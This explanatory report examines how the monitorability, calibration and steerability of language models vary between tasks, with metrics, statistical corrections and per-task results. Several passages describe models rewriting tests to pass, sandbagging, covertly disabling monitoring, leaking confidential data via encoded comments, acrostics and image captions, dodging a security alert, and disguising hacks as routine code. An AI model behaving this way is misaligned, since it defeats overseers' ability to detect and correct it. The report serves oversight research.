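# Why the controllability of an AI model depends on the task as well as the model

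## What is controllability, and what does it mean for it to depend on the task?

The controllability of an AI model is how far people can see what the model is doing, trust the confidence it states and change its behaviour. This report is mostly about large language models, which are trained on text and can answer questions, write software and, with tools such as a web browser, carry out long jobs under little supervision. The same model often does very different work for different users, such as a clinic and a software company, and it may be much more controllable in one setting than in the other.

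Engineering standards define the word more narrowly. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a specification from two international standards bodies, defines controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a controller intervene in its functioning. The controller may be a human or another external agent, but the system "does not control itself". To be controllable, the system must show its state to the controller, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change that state.

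A thermostat meets both conditions easily. A language model meets the second only partly, since it may follow an instruction in one conversation but not in the next. It also has no gauge that shows its state in a readable form, so people have to infer the state from what the model writes and does, including its own statements of how sure it is. It therefore makes sense to assess a language model's monitorability, calibration and steerability separately, and to treat each as a matter of degree.

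### Monitorability, calibration and steerability

Imagine a single assistant that writes code for a company's programmers and answers health questions from the rest of the staff.

When a programmer asks an AI model to repair a program that fails its tests, the model can repair the program, or it can rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes. Many current models, known as reasoning models, write a chain of thought (CoT), which is text the model writes for itself before it answers or acts. If the plan to rewrite the tests appears there, a monitor can catch it. A monitor is a second model, or a person, that reads the reasoning, the actions or both and judges what the model is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated monitor as a system that flags suspicious interactions, which a developer can then block, replace or review.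 Monitorability is how accurately a given monitor can infer a stated property of the model's behaviour from what it gets to see. The usual score combines the share of bad cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it leaves alone. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) stresses that monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model. A more capable monitor can infer more from the same reasoning, so a monitorability score means little unless the monitor is named.

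Next, someone asks whether two common medicines are safe together, and the assistant replies that they are and that it is 90% sure. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If nine in ten of its "90% sure" answers are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only six in ten are, it is overconfident, and the person asking cannot tell this from a single answer. Researchers combine these gaps across all confidence levels into a calibration error. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish calibration from alignment, which concerns whether behaviour follows human goals. A model can do what its developers intended and still be too sure of wrong answers. They cite a finding that frontier models produced false or unsupported content in 23.4% of medical reasoning tasks and expressed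 high confidence even then.

The company also gives the assistant a standing instruction to send anyone who mentions chest pain to the emergency services before it writes anything else. Steerability is how reliably an instruction, or an intervention inside the model, moves the model's behaviour in the intended direction. The intervention is often a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that researchers add to the model's internal activity while it runs. Here the measure would be how often the instruction works across the many ways people describe chest pain. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) defines steerability more broadly, as the capacity to adhere to a wide range of goals that users specify. It describes a typical failure in which models trained to be fluent as helpful assistants then do badly at playing anyone else, such as a six-year-old child.

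None of the three guarantees the others. The assistant might follow the chest-pain rule every time while its "90% sure" means very little.

Any comparison also has to specify each model's reasoning effort, the setting for how much it reasons before it answers. OpenAI found that models that reason longer tend to be easier to monitor. A smaller model at high effort could roughly match a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor, though it would use more computation.

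### Control over a model and control by a model

Controllability also has a second sense, chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability, which is a model's ability to shape what its own chain of thought says. While it is good for people to have more control over a model, high CoT controllability is worrying, because a model that can shape its reasoning at will could also keep a bad plan out of the text a monitor reads.

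OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports tests of 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 problems, each with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a certain keyword. The frontier models of the time complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They often wrote in the chain of thought that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it.

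A model that followed an instruction about lowercase letters would normally count as more steerable. In this test, compliance is a bad sign only because it stands in for something much harder to test, a model's ability to disguise its reasoning of its own accord. OpenAI grants that this proxy may over- or underestimate that ability. It may also combine different abilities. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found that only skill at leaving things out of the reasoning is sometimes associated with lower monitorability, while skill at adding material or changing the style is mostly associated with higher monitorability. In this report, "controllability" without the prefix "CoT" always means the control that people have.

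### What counts as a task

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines a task as an "action required to achieve a specific goal". Its examples include classification, translation and navigating through a physical space. The definition doesn't limit how broad a task can be, so "answer health questions" and "convert this dose to millilitres" both count. For questions of control, it helps to define a task more narrowly, as a kind of work that has the same inputs, goal, available tools and potential harm from failure. A domain, such as health, is a group of related tasks.

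Car makers already treat controllability as dependent on the situation. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, has four classes of controllability, from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or uncontrollable). *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the class reflects the chance that a driver can avert harm from a hazardous event. The same car can therefore be C0 for one event and C3 for another.

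How controllable a model appears also depends on how specifically the task is defined. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which uses "controllable" to mean only steerability, tests how well three small open models can be steered towards the same aims at three levels of detail. The aim might be a more self-reliant personality at the top level, expressing that personality through talk of self-directed choices at the middle level, and using the word "self-authored" at the bottom level. With one method that alters internal activity, the model Gemma-2-9B scored 2.76 out of 4 at the top level and 0.07 at the bottom. Plain instructions in the prompt scored around 3 at every level. Testing only the top level would therefore have made the two methods look nearly equal.

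Coarse cuts bring a different problem, because someone has to decide how to average the scores. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) typically averages scores within categories such as mathematics, and then averages the categories. This is reasonable, but it makes the overall score depend on how the tests are sorted into categories. Suppose a model scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three tests. If the two high scores share a category, the overall score is 0.6. If one of them shares a category with the low score instead, the same three scores give 0.75.

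Tasks can also be divided too finely. Each further division leaves fewer test cases per task, and if every prompt is its own task, we can't use a test of one to predict how the model will behave on the next. A sensible rule is to split a task where one of the four features changes enough to matter. For example, explaining a blood-test result and recommending a dose are both health tasks, but they are worth separating because a mistake in the dose can do harm within hours.

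### A weak claim and a strong one

People who say that controllability depends on the task may have either of two claims in mind. The weak claim is that some tasks are harder to control for every model. The strong claim is that the ranking of models changes with the task. An invented example brings out the difference. Suppose two models have the following scores, between 0 and 1, for some part of controllability, say monitorability:

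| | Coding | Health questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Model A is the better choice for the programmers and model B for the people with health questions, but a buyer who sees only the averages, which are equal, has no reason to prefer either. If the company can run both, each on the task it suits, the average rises to 0.8. If it can run only one, the choice seems to depend on the mix of work, since A has the higher weighted score once coding makes up more than half of it. But A still scores 0.5 on health, however much of the work is coding.

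If model B had scored 0.7 on coding and 0.3 on health, the example would support only the weak claim. Both models would score 0.4 lower on health than on coding, and A would be the better choice for every task.

Statisticians write such scores as a sum:

score = overall mean + model effect + task effect + interaction

In the table, the overall mean is 0.7, both model effects are zero, and the task effect is +0.1 for coding and −0.1 for health. The remaining differences are the interaction, which is +0.1 for A on coding and B on health, and −0.1 in the other two cells. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on the same task removes the overall mean and the task effect. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) relies on this cancellation in its analysis of leaderboards for AI agents, where anything that shifts all models equally does not affect their relative standing. So the weak claim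 is about the task effect, and the strong claim is about the interaction, which must also be large enough to outweigh any gap between the model effects. For example, if one model scores 0.9 and 0.6 on two tasks and another scores 0.7 and 0.5, there is an interaction, but the first model still scores higher on both tasks.

Both patterns occur in real data. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports an example of the weak pattern. Across the models and methods in its comparison, surface features such as emoji use or punctuation were consistently harder to steer than more abstract features.

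*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) offers suggestive evidence for the strong claim. Cacioli gave 20 models 524 questions in six domains and had them keep or withdraw each answer. The score is the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones. A high score means that a model withdraws mainly its mistakes, which is closely related to good calibration. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored from +8.3 percentage points on questions about learning to +93.0 on questions about executive function, such as switching between rules. That spread alone would fit the weak claim. But the gap between two other models also changed with the domain. On the calibration questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +51.7 and GLM-5 scored 0.0, while on social cognition Haiku scored +56.2 and GLM-5 scored +59.1. Each model took the battery only once, so GLM-5's three-point lead on social cognition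 may be chance, but Haiku's lead of more than fifty points on calibration was still absent there.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) found a starker divergence in a related property, sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with users in order to please them. Gringras kept the questions the same and changed only the software around the model, which split each question into parts, sent these to separate calls of the model and merged the results. Claude Opus 4.6 became more sycophantic by 16.8 percentage points and Llama 4 became less sycophantic by 18.8, so an effect shared by both models cannot explain the changes.

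The order of models can also appear to change because of how they are measured. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran 13 open models through five benchmarks of harmful requests and scored every set of answers with every benchmark's scorer. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, but one finance model's rank ranged over nine positions. Changing the scorer on the same answers tended to move the results more than changing the questions did, though this held for only 8 of the 13 models. Anyone who makes the strong claim about monitorability should therefore use the same monitor on both tasks and have some reason to think it works equally well on both.

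*FlowEval* (2026), a study of models that drive robots, uses a further check: it correlates task scores across models. If the same tasks are hard for every model, the correlations are high and a task effect explains the data. *FlowEval* found low correlations, which suggest an interaction between model and task, or noise.

How much testing a deployment needs depends on which claim is true. If only the weak one held, someone could measure once how much harder health is than coding, then subtract that amount from any model's coding score to estimate its health score. Under the strong claim, each model needs its own test on each task. A single score per model can then lead a company to deploy a model on a task where the score overstates its controllability. Suppose the company requires an average of 0.6 before release. Model A passes with 0.7 and is deployed to answer health questions, where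 it scores 0.5, although every number in its documentation is correct. Gringras estimated the reliability of one composite safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, and concluded that such a score is no basis for deciding whether to deploy a model.

Often there may be no health figure. A task-coverage gap is a task that a deployed model performs but on which nobody has tested the relevant safety property. Such gaps make it harder to build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Even a score on the right task needs a threshold, which may differ between tasks. Korbak and colleagues wrote that it was unclear what level of monitorability is sufficient for safety in a given domain. A score of 0.7 may be enough for code that a colleague reviews before it runs,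 but too low for advice about medicines that someone acts on the same evening.

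## How is monitorability measured on a given task?

A monitorability score compares a monitor's judgement with what the model did, so the evaluators need an independent way to establish what it did. Much of the work since December 2025 relies on a suite that OpenAI published that month, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, describes the procedure. After the model performs a task, a monitor reads some or all of what the model wrote and did and answers a question, such as whether the model cheated. The evaluators then check the monitor's answer against a grader's label.

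### Three kinds of evaluation

The suite has three archetypes, which differ in where the label comes from.

An outcome-property evaluation uses a property of the model's output that a grader can measure reliably. For example, if a coding assistant cheats by rewriting the tests, a grader can confirm it from the changed files. The monitor has to predict the cheating from the model's reasoning or actions.

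A process evaluation tests whether the monitor can identify the steps a model took to reach its answer. The task must have few valid ways to solve it, which human experts list. One example is a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve. Van Deventer and colleagues, who ran six of the suite's evaluations on 12 models, had the monitor name the theorems each model applied without showing it that model's final answer.

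An intervention evaluation changes one thing in the model's situation and tests whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the model's behaviour. Suppose evaluators ask the model a multiple-choice question about a medicine many times, and in half of the runs add a line saying that the user's pharmacist favours answer B. If the model picks B much more often with the line than without it, the line influenced the model, and the monitor should find signs of that influence in the reasoning. OpenAI points out that this tests whether a monitor can detect why behaviour changed, while most control tests look only at whether a behaviour occurred.

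Some archetypes are more relevant to safety than others. Catching a rewritten test is what a monitor would have to do in a real deployment. Recognising a theorem mostly shows how fully the model writes out its steps, and noticing the pharmacist's influence shows how openly the model states what influenced it. Good scores on those two are only indirect evidence that a plan to cheat would be visible.

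### What the monitor gets to see

Evaluators can run the same test with three monitor scopes. A CoT-only monitor gets the inputs and the chain of thought. An action-only monitor gets the inputs, the model's outputs, its tool calls and their results. A full-context monitor gets all of these. OpenAI uses the full-context scope to monitor Astra in production.

Comparing the scopes shows whether the evidence of misbehavior is in the CoT or the actions. If a model rewrites the tests without reasoning about it, a CoT-only monitor will miss the edit, but an action-only monitor can detect it. Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, is easier to detect from the CoT, because a deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake when the monitor sees only actions.

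In some tests, evaluators instruct the model to carry out a secret side task alongside its ordinary work. They remove that instruction from the record they give the monitor, because it would reveal the side task.

### The score and a worked example

The usual score is g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR), or sensitivity, is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags. The true negative rate (TNR), or specificity, is the share of clean runs that it doesn't flag. Suppose a model hacks the tests in 50 of 250 coding runs, and the monitor flags 45 of the 50 hacks and 10 of the 200 clean runs. Its TPR is 0.9 and its TNR is 0.95, so g-mean², the product of the two, is 0.855.

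A monitor that flags runs at random scores at most 0.25, which it gets by flagging half of them (0.5 × 0.5). A monitor that flags every run, or none, scores 0. Measured by plain accuracy, a monitor that flags nothing would score 80% in the example, even though it misses every hack.

Many studies of classifiers use a different score, F1, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are correct. F1 misleads when the tasks or models in a comparison misbehave at different rates. Here is the same monitor, with the same two rates, on a model that hacks less often:

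| Hacks | Clean runs | Hacks caught | False alarms | F1 | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 45 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.855 |
| 10 | 240 | 9 | 12 | 0.58 | 0.855 |

The monitor performs no worse in the second row, but there are fewer hacks to find and more clean runs that could raise false alarms. Judged by F1, the better-behaved model would therefore look much harder to monitor. F1 can also make a model look easier to monitor than it is. If a model hacked in 200 of 250 runs, a monitor that flagged all 250 would have an F1 of 0.89.

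Precision still matters to the people who review the flags, and g-mean² does not measure it. In the second row, 12 of the 21 flags are false. The score also doesn't show which kind of error is more common. A monitor that catches 60% of hacks with no false alarms scores 0.6, and so does one that catches every hack but flags 40% of runs without a hack. The first may be useless against a dangerous act, and the second would soon exhaust its reviewers. Both rates are therefore worth reporting alongside the score.

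### Scoring an influence that no single run reveals

In an intervention evaluation, nobody can tell from one run whether the pharmacist's line decided the answer, because the model might have picked B anyway. The evaluators can only compare groups of runs. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, sample each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, and calculate

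total effect = p₁ − p₀

where p₁ is the share of runs with the change that end in the target answer, and p₀ is the share without it.

Say the model picks B in 6 of 30 runs without the line and in 15 of 30 with it. The total effect is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Dividing this by p₁ (0.5) gives 0.6, so at least 60% of the 15 B answers, or nine, are due to the line, although it is impossible to say which ones.

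A monitor therefore can't be expected to flag all 15. The formula in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) allows for this by dividing the share of these runs that the monitor flags by the 0.6 and capping the result at 1. A monitor that flags six of the 15 scores 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67, and one that flags nine or more scores 1. The full g-mean² version also penalises false alarms by combining the sensitivity with two specificity terms, one for runs with the change and one for runs without it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) drops the second term because it hardly varied between the versions of the model under study.

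Such choices make it risky to compare numbers from different papers. The looped-model study reports only sensitivity, so a monitor that flagged every run would get a perfect score. Van Deventer and colleagues report the unsquared geometric mean for outcome properties and sensitivity alone for process evaluations. The monitor in the coding example would score 0.855 on the squared geometric mean, about 0.92 on the unsquared one and 0.9 on sensitivity.

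### A weak monitor can make a task look opaque

A low score can mean that the relevant information is missing from the chain of thought, or that it is there in a form the monitor can't understand. Guan and colleagues separate these two failures and note that a chain of thought needn't be complete to be monitorable. For example, a model doing long multiplication may skip the step 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor that already knows this fact can still follow the reasoning. By the same logic, a monitor that knows little medicine may fail to follow medical reasoning that a doctor would understand.

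A monitor can fail simply because the task is difficult. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports that a jury of language models performed weakly on security problems, even though it had the reference answer. The paper does not conclude that the reasoning was unreadable, since security experts or code analysis tools might have done better. It recommends stating the class of monitor, the baseline and the type of failure with every monitorability result.

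The best monitor can also change with the task. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* compared language-model monitors with simpler methods trained on examples of each task, including classifiers based on word frequencies. The simpler methods did better on six of nine tasks, in some cases by a wide margin, while the language models were level or better on several others. This is the same kind of interaction as in the previous section, but between monitor and task. If a model scores 0.9 on coding and 0.5 on health with one monitor, the gap may be due to the monitor.

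One remedy is to try several monitors on the same runs. OpenAI did this with GPT-5 Thinking and found that monitors did better with more reasoning effort and with greater capability. In a separate test on o4-mini, extra reasoning improved the monitor's performance faster when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers. A monitor that does little reasoning may therefore understate the value of the chain of thought especially. If the gap between coding and health shrinks as the monitor improves, at least part of it was due to the monitor. The model is a more likely cause if the gap persists with the best monitor available, though a better monitor might still close it.

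### Small samples and false effects

Even with a suitable monitor, a task can produce too few hacks to support a comparison with other tasks. If a monitor catches 45 of 50 hacks, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 0.79 to 0.96. The measured catch rates on two tasks with 50 hacks each could therefore differ by 0.1 by chance. If the monitor catches three out of three, the true rate could be as low as 0.44.

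OpenAI sets the minimum support for outcome-property tests at three positive cases. For intervention tests, at least 10% of the problems must show a detectable effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* uses a looser threshold of 5%. These rules prevent the worst errors, but a score from a test that barely meets them is still very uncertain.

They also leave blanks, most likely where a model rarely cheats on a task, because a monitor then has little to catch. OpenAI expects this problem to grow as models become better aligned. Its "neutral" evaluations, in which the model does nothing wrong, would still work, but OpenAI says how well they predict real failures is an open question. Such a blank is a task-coverage gap even though someone ran the test.

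Across hundreds of problems in an intervention test, chance differences between runs can make a model look less monitorable than it is. Suppose the pharmacist's line has no influence, but the model happens to pick B in 6 of 30 runs without it and 12 of 30 with it. The apparent effect is 0.2, and the formula implies that the line caused at least half of the 12 answers. A good monitor correctly flags nothing, and so scores 0.

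OpenAI's original rule kept every problem with a measured effect above zero. When no problem has a real effect, about half will pass that rule by chance. A stricter filter requires the effect to exceed 1.96 times its standard error, and would reject the example above, where the ratio is 1.73. But if the same runs are used both to select and to score problems, the filter favors problems whose effects were overestimated by chance. The remaining effects are then too large on average, and so is the share of answers that the monitor has to explain.

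In April 2026 Guan and colleagues released a fix called cross-fit filtering. For each problem, they randomly assign 18 of the 30 runs in each group to a filtering set and apply the stricter filter only to those runs. If the problem passes, they score it on the other 12 runs in each group, provided these also show a positive effect. Chance results in the first set therefore don't affect the score from the second. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same two stages for the same reason.

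The filter can exclude problems where the line has a real but weak influence. If the model picks B in 4 of the 18 filtering runs without the line, it must pick B in at least 10 of the 18 runs with the line for the problem to count. A rise from 4 to 9 could well be real, but it is too small to qualify. The test therefore measures how visible strong influences are, and weak ones may be harder to see.

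The correction has overturned one result. Late in a long training run at OpenAI, monitorability on the sandbagging evaluation seemed to fall, as if the model had learned to hide its underperformance. When the researchers read samples, they found that the model was mostly making mistakes rather than underperforming deliberately. Many of the wrong answers were on problems where the prompt had little effect, and they were often not the wrong answers the prompt had hinted at. Under the new filter, too few problems qualify from about step 600 onwards for OpenAI to report a score.

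Filtering still can't make two models' scores fully comparable. A hint may change one model's answer but not another's, so the two models can be scored on different problems from the same set. Evaluators could compare the models only on problems that qualify for both, but that would leave even fewer cases.

### When the label is wrong

So far the grader has always been right, but the monitor and grader can disagree because they apply different standards. The Astra card contains several examples, which OpenAI found only by reading the records by hand.

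Astra scored slightly higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Confirmation Consent, a test of whether the model gets approval before certain actions. The reviewers concluded that the difference meant little because the two models' chains of thought barely overlapped in length, there were few positive cases, and most of the misses were mismatches between monitor and grader. Sometimes the model relied on approval the user gave in a later message, which the CoT-only monitor couldn't see. In other cases the monitor and the grader disagreed about which file operation needed approval. When the monitor saw only actions, Astra's lead at medium reasoning effort came mostly from two cases the monitor missed in Sol's runs.

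Impossible Coding Tasks set requirements that a model can't meet without cheating. Sol lost points on them because the monitor raised false alarms on runs that the grader had labeled clean. In some of these runs, Sol tried a hack and then reversed it, or used timing tricks that looked suspicious. Whether a reversed hack should count depends on how a hack is defined, but the score is calculated as if the grader's label were correct. This kind of test also assumes that the task is impossible. If the grader labels every passing run a hack and a strong model finds an honest solution, the monitor loses a point for correctly judging that run clean.

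Changing the definition can change the results considerably. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a study of whether reasoning reflects what drove the answer, compares a simple text search for any mention of a hint with a language model that judges whether the hint led to the conclusion. A model that mentions the hint and then rejects it passes the first test but not the second. The paper recommends running at least two classifiers and reporting a range, and gives 69.7% to 82.6% as an example. A ten-point gap between two tasks would be hard to interpret with a range that wide.

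Even a correct score can be easy to misread. At high reasoning effort on ShadeArena, a test with secret side tasks, Astra was easier than Sol to catch from its actions. Both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used acrostics and image captions. OpenAI concluded that Astra was worse at hiding the leak but no less inclined to hide it.

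### Thresholds, and models that behave differently under test

Many monitors give each run a suspicion score and flag the runs that score above a chosen threshold. Suppose a monitor ranks every hack above every clean run but gives no hack a score above 0.5. With the threshold at 0.5, its g-mean² is 0, although a lower threshold could have made it 1. For this reason, *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* also reports AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen innocent one. In this example, AUC is 1. Perfect scores can also hide differences between tasks, since two tasks on which a monitor makes no errors both get 1, even if one is much closer to the limit of the monitor's abilities.

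For tests with side tasks, evaluators can instead fix the false-alarm rate in advance. They first run the model on the main task alone and set the threshold so that the monitor flags, say, 5% of those innocent runs. They then add the side task and count how often the model completes it without being flagged. This allows models and tasks to be compared at the same false-alarm rate. But with 200 innocent runs, only about ten of them determine the threshold. The count also depends on both how well the model avoids detection and how often it can complete the side task. If a model completes the side task in 50 of 100 runs and the monitor flags 40 of those, it succeeds undetected in 10% of all runs, but in 20% of the runs in which it completed the task. The first percentage could be lower for a less able model simply because it fails the side task more often.

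The conclusion also depends on how strict the standard is. In a sabotage test built from employees' coding sessions, OpenAI told Astra to do a real coding job and secretly carry out a second task, such as disabling a monitoring system. A full-context monitor that OpenAI had designed for high sensitivity, with little concern for false alarms, caught almost all successful sabotage. But Astra sometimes avoided triggering the production system's top-priority alert, which pages the security team.

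None of these corrections helps if the model behaves differently during testing. OpenAI instructed Astra and Sol to be either more or less monitorable on Impossible Coding Tasks. Sol's hacks were about equally easy to catch either way. The monitor caught fewer of Astra's hacks when Astra was told to be less monitorable, but telling it to be more monitorable brought no improvement. Astra therefore seems unable to raise its score above its normal level, at least on this test. This is only partly reassuring, because a model could reason normally during evaluations and hide more in deployment, and its score would then overstate how monitorable it is in deployment.

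## How much does one model's monitorability differ between tasks?

One model can score almost 100% on one task and about 30% on another, even with the same monitor and scoring rule. The most detailed figures come from *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, which reports results for eight tasks separately. Its main subjects are Ouro-2.6B and Ouro-1.4B, two small open models from ByteDance with 2.6 and 1.4 billion parameters. A looped model passes its calculations through the same layers several times for each word it writes, so it can do more computation without putting any of it into text. The number of passes is called the loop depth, and both Ouro models use 4 by default.

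### Eight tasks, two model sizes

Every question in the study contains a cue, and the monitor must judge whether the model relied on it. In five of the tasks, the cue is the correct answer, which the prompt presents as the user's guess. In the other three, the cue is a condition the model should take into account. For example, one preference question asks which of four morning plans to choose and mentions that the user feels steadier when the day starts on autopilot.

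The table gives the scores in percent, at the default loop depth and with no instruction to hide the cue. The monitor reads the reasoning and the final answer in the first two columns of scores, and only the answer in the last column.

| Task | Cue | Ouro-2.6B | Ouro-1.4B | Ouro-2.6B, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law judgment | condition | 99.8 | 100.0 | 95.6 |
| Knowledge | condition | 100.0 | 99.5 | 80.0 |
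| Preference | condition | 99.7 | 100.0 | 83.1 |
| Logic | answer | 83.4 | 78.8 | 1.1 |
| Science | answer | 64.8 | 57.0 | 5.0 |
| Engineering | answer | 61.0 | 78.3 | 14.3 |
| Health | answer | 57.1 | 39.2 | 4.2 |
| Safety | answer | 31.7 | 35.2 | 4.1 |
| Average | | 74.7 | 73.5 | 35.9 |

How much the monitor needs the chain of thought also depends on the task. Reading the reasoning as well as the answer raises the monitor's score by only about four points on law judgments, but by 82 on logic, because the final answer there almost never mentions the guess. A company without access to the model's reasoning would therefore lose little oversight on law judgments but nearly all of it on logic.

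The type of cue changes along with the subject, so the fall from about 100% on law to 57% on health doesn't show that medicine is harder to monitor than law. A model usually has to mention a condition to explain an answer that depends on it. But if the prompt supplies the right answer, the model can write out a solution that looks like its own work. Even among the five tasks with an answer cue, though, Ouro-2.6B's scores range over more than 50 points.

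The safety score may be too low. Ouro-2.6B got 54% of the safety questions right without the guess and 68% with it. On health, the guess raised its success rate from 3% to 63%. The researchers counted every question on which the guess appeared to help, with only a handful of runs per question, so chance effects like those described in the previous section probably lower the safety score. The health score is more reliable because the model hardly ever got those questions right without the guess.

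The monitor may also work better on some tasks than on others. The researchers compared it with two other models only on logic, where all three gave the same verdict in more than 90% of cases.

### Does the task matter more than the model?

For the two Ouro models, the task matters far more than the model. Their average scores differ by 1.2 points, while each model's scores range over more than 60 points across tasks. The task accounts for about 96% of the variance in the 16 scores, the interaction between task and model for almost 4%, and the model for less than 0.1%. Without the three condition tasks, the shares are about 89%, 11% and 0.3%.

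The interaction between model and task is small by comparison but large enough to change the order of the models. Ouro-2.6B leads by 18 points on health and trails by 17 on engineering. The same reversal appears at loop depths of 6 and 8, so it is probably not due to chance in one set of runs, although the study has only 65 health questions and 100 engineering questions.

Two small models from one developer can't show how much models differ in general. They probably share much of their training, and models from different developers might differ much more. The comparison is also biased towards finding that the task matters more than the model, because a range over eight tasks will tend to be wider than a range over two models.

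A fairer comparison in the same study uses seven more models from five families. When the monitor read only the chain of thought, the models' averages ranged from 66% for Qwen3.5-2B to 81% for Nanbeige4.2-3B, a spread of 15 points. The task averages ranged from 35% on science to 99% on preference, a spread of 64 points. The weak pattern is very clear here, since all seven models scored higher on every condition task than on any answer task.

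The ranking of models by monitorability also changes between tasks. Gemma-4-E4B scored 23 points higher than GLM-4.7-Flash on engineering but 32 points lower on logic. The lowest-scoring task was safety for both Ouro models and science for six of the other seven.

Van Deventer and colleagues found a similar spread among 12 open models, some of them much larger. Two of their tests, Memory Advice and Scruples, use the same scoring rule. In Memory Advice, stored information about the user can influence a recommendation, and every model scored between 0.87 and 0.98. In Scruples, a suggestion pushes the model towards a wrong moral judgement, and no model scored above 0.22. Every model was therefore far less monitorable on Scruples than any model was on Memory Advice. The models' averages over all six tests ranged only from 0.57 to 0.73, though these averages mix different scoring rules.

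Their results also include the largest reversal so far in how two models rank. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.91 on difficult science questions with a hint and 0.07 on a sandbagging test, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.18 and 0.88. Either model could therefore look much safer than the other, depending on the test. Both tests are noisy, and few questions qualified for the sandbagging score, but the gaps between the models, 0.73 and 0.81, are several times as large as the stated errors.

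### A steady average can hide large changes

Doubling Ouro-2.6B's loop depth from 4 to 8 barely changed its average score, from 74.7% to 74.8%, but it raised the health score by 14 points and lowered the science score by 14. A developer who tracked only the average would have missed both changes. The smaller model's health score also rose, by 23 points, and its science score fell by 13.

In those runs, nobody asked the model to hide anything. When the prompt told Ouro-1.4B not to reveal the cue, and the monitor read only the chain of thought, the same doubling cut its logic score from 78% to 42% but raised its health score from 39% to 59%. Neither poorer performance nor shorter reasoning explained such changes, and the mechanism remains unknown.

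Pressure to hide can make a model easier to monitor. In another version of the prompt, the researchers told the models to use the guess but warned that a monitor would look for signs of it. Each of the seven comparison models' average chain-of-thought score rose by 8 to 20 points, probably because the text the monitor was reading included the models' discussion of the plan to hide the guess.

But the warning did not have this effect on every task. Qwen3.5-4B's score rose from 29% to 93% on engineering and fell from 83% to 55% on logic. Engineering had been one of its hardest tasks to monitor and logic one of its easier ones, so the scores without pressure did not reliably predict the scores under pressure.

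### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, test by test

These are all open models, which are less capable than frontier models. The most useful comparison for frontier models is OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives separate results for each test environment. In this part of its testing, OpenAI did not push the models to evade the monitor.

At medium reasoning effort, Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than Sol's in almost every environment. But Astra's chains of thought were also much shorter at that setting, and more often empty or nearly empty, so OpenAI also compared the two models at equal chain-of-thought lengths.

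At the longer lengths, the gap largely closes on ShadeArena, Impossible Coding Tasks and Health Queries: Missing Evidence, but it persists on Destructive Actions and Health Queries: Patient Opinion. The last two are intervention evaluations. In both, the intervention shifts Astra's answers over many runs, but the chain of thought gives a reason that looks independent of it, so more text doesn't help the monitor much.

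At shorter lengths, once OpenAI excluded empty chains of thought, Astra was no less monitorable than Sol on Missing Evidence and only slightly less on ShadeArena. It was still less monitorable on Impossible Coding Tasks. OpenAI attributes this gap mostly to where the monitor drew the line between suspicious and innocent reasoning, and partly to Astra's wording. Astra often described its workaround as normal code modularisation, while Sol was more explicit about bypassing the constraint. The monitor was Sol, so using a monitor from another developer would be a useful check on this gap.

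Two of these tests are about health, and the gap closes on only one of them. Whether Astra is as monitorable as Sol on health questions therefore depends on the question. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), a study of four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, describes a more concerning health task. In this difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex strongly influences the model's answers, but the chain of thought almost never mentions that influence.

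A doctor who read the model's reasoning for one patient could find it sensible and still miss the problem. The problem would show up only when comparing many runs, half with a male patient and half with a female one. Reading individual chains of thought is therefore the wrong way to monitor this task, however good the monitor is.

### The order reverses when the monitor sees only actions

Astra consistently scores higher than Sol overall with a monitor that sees only the models' actions. Some of this lead is misleading, because it comes from Astra's obvious leaks on ShadeArena and the monitor's mistakes about Sol on two other tests.

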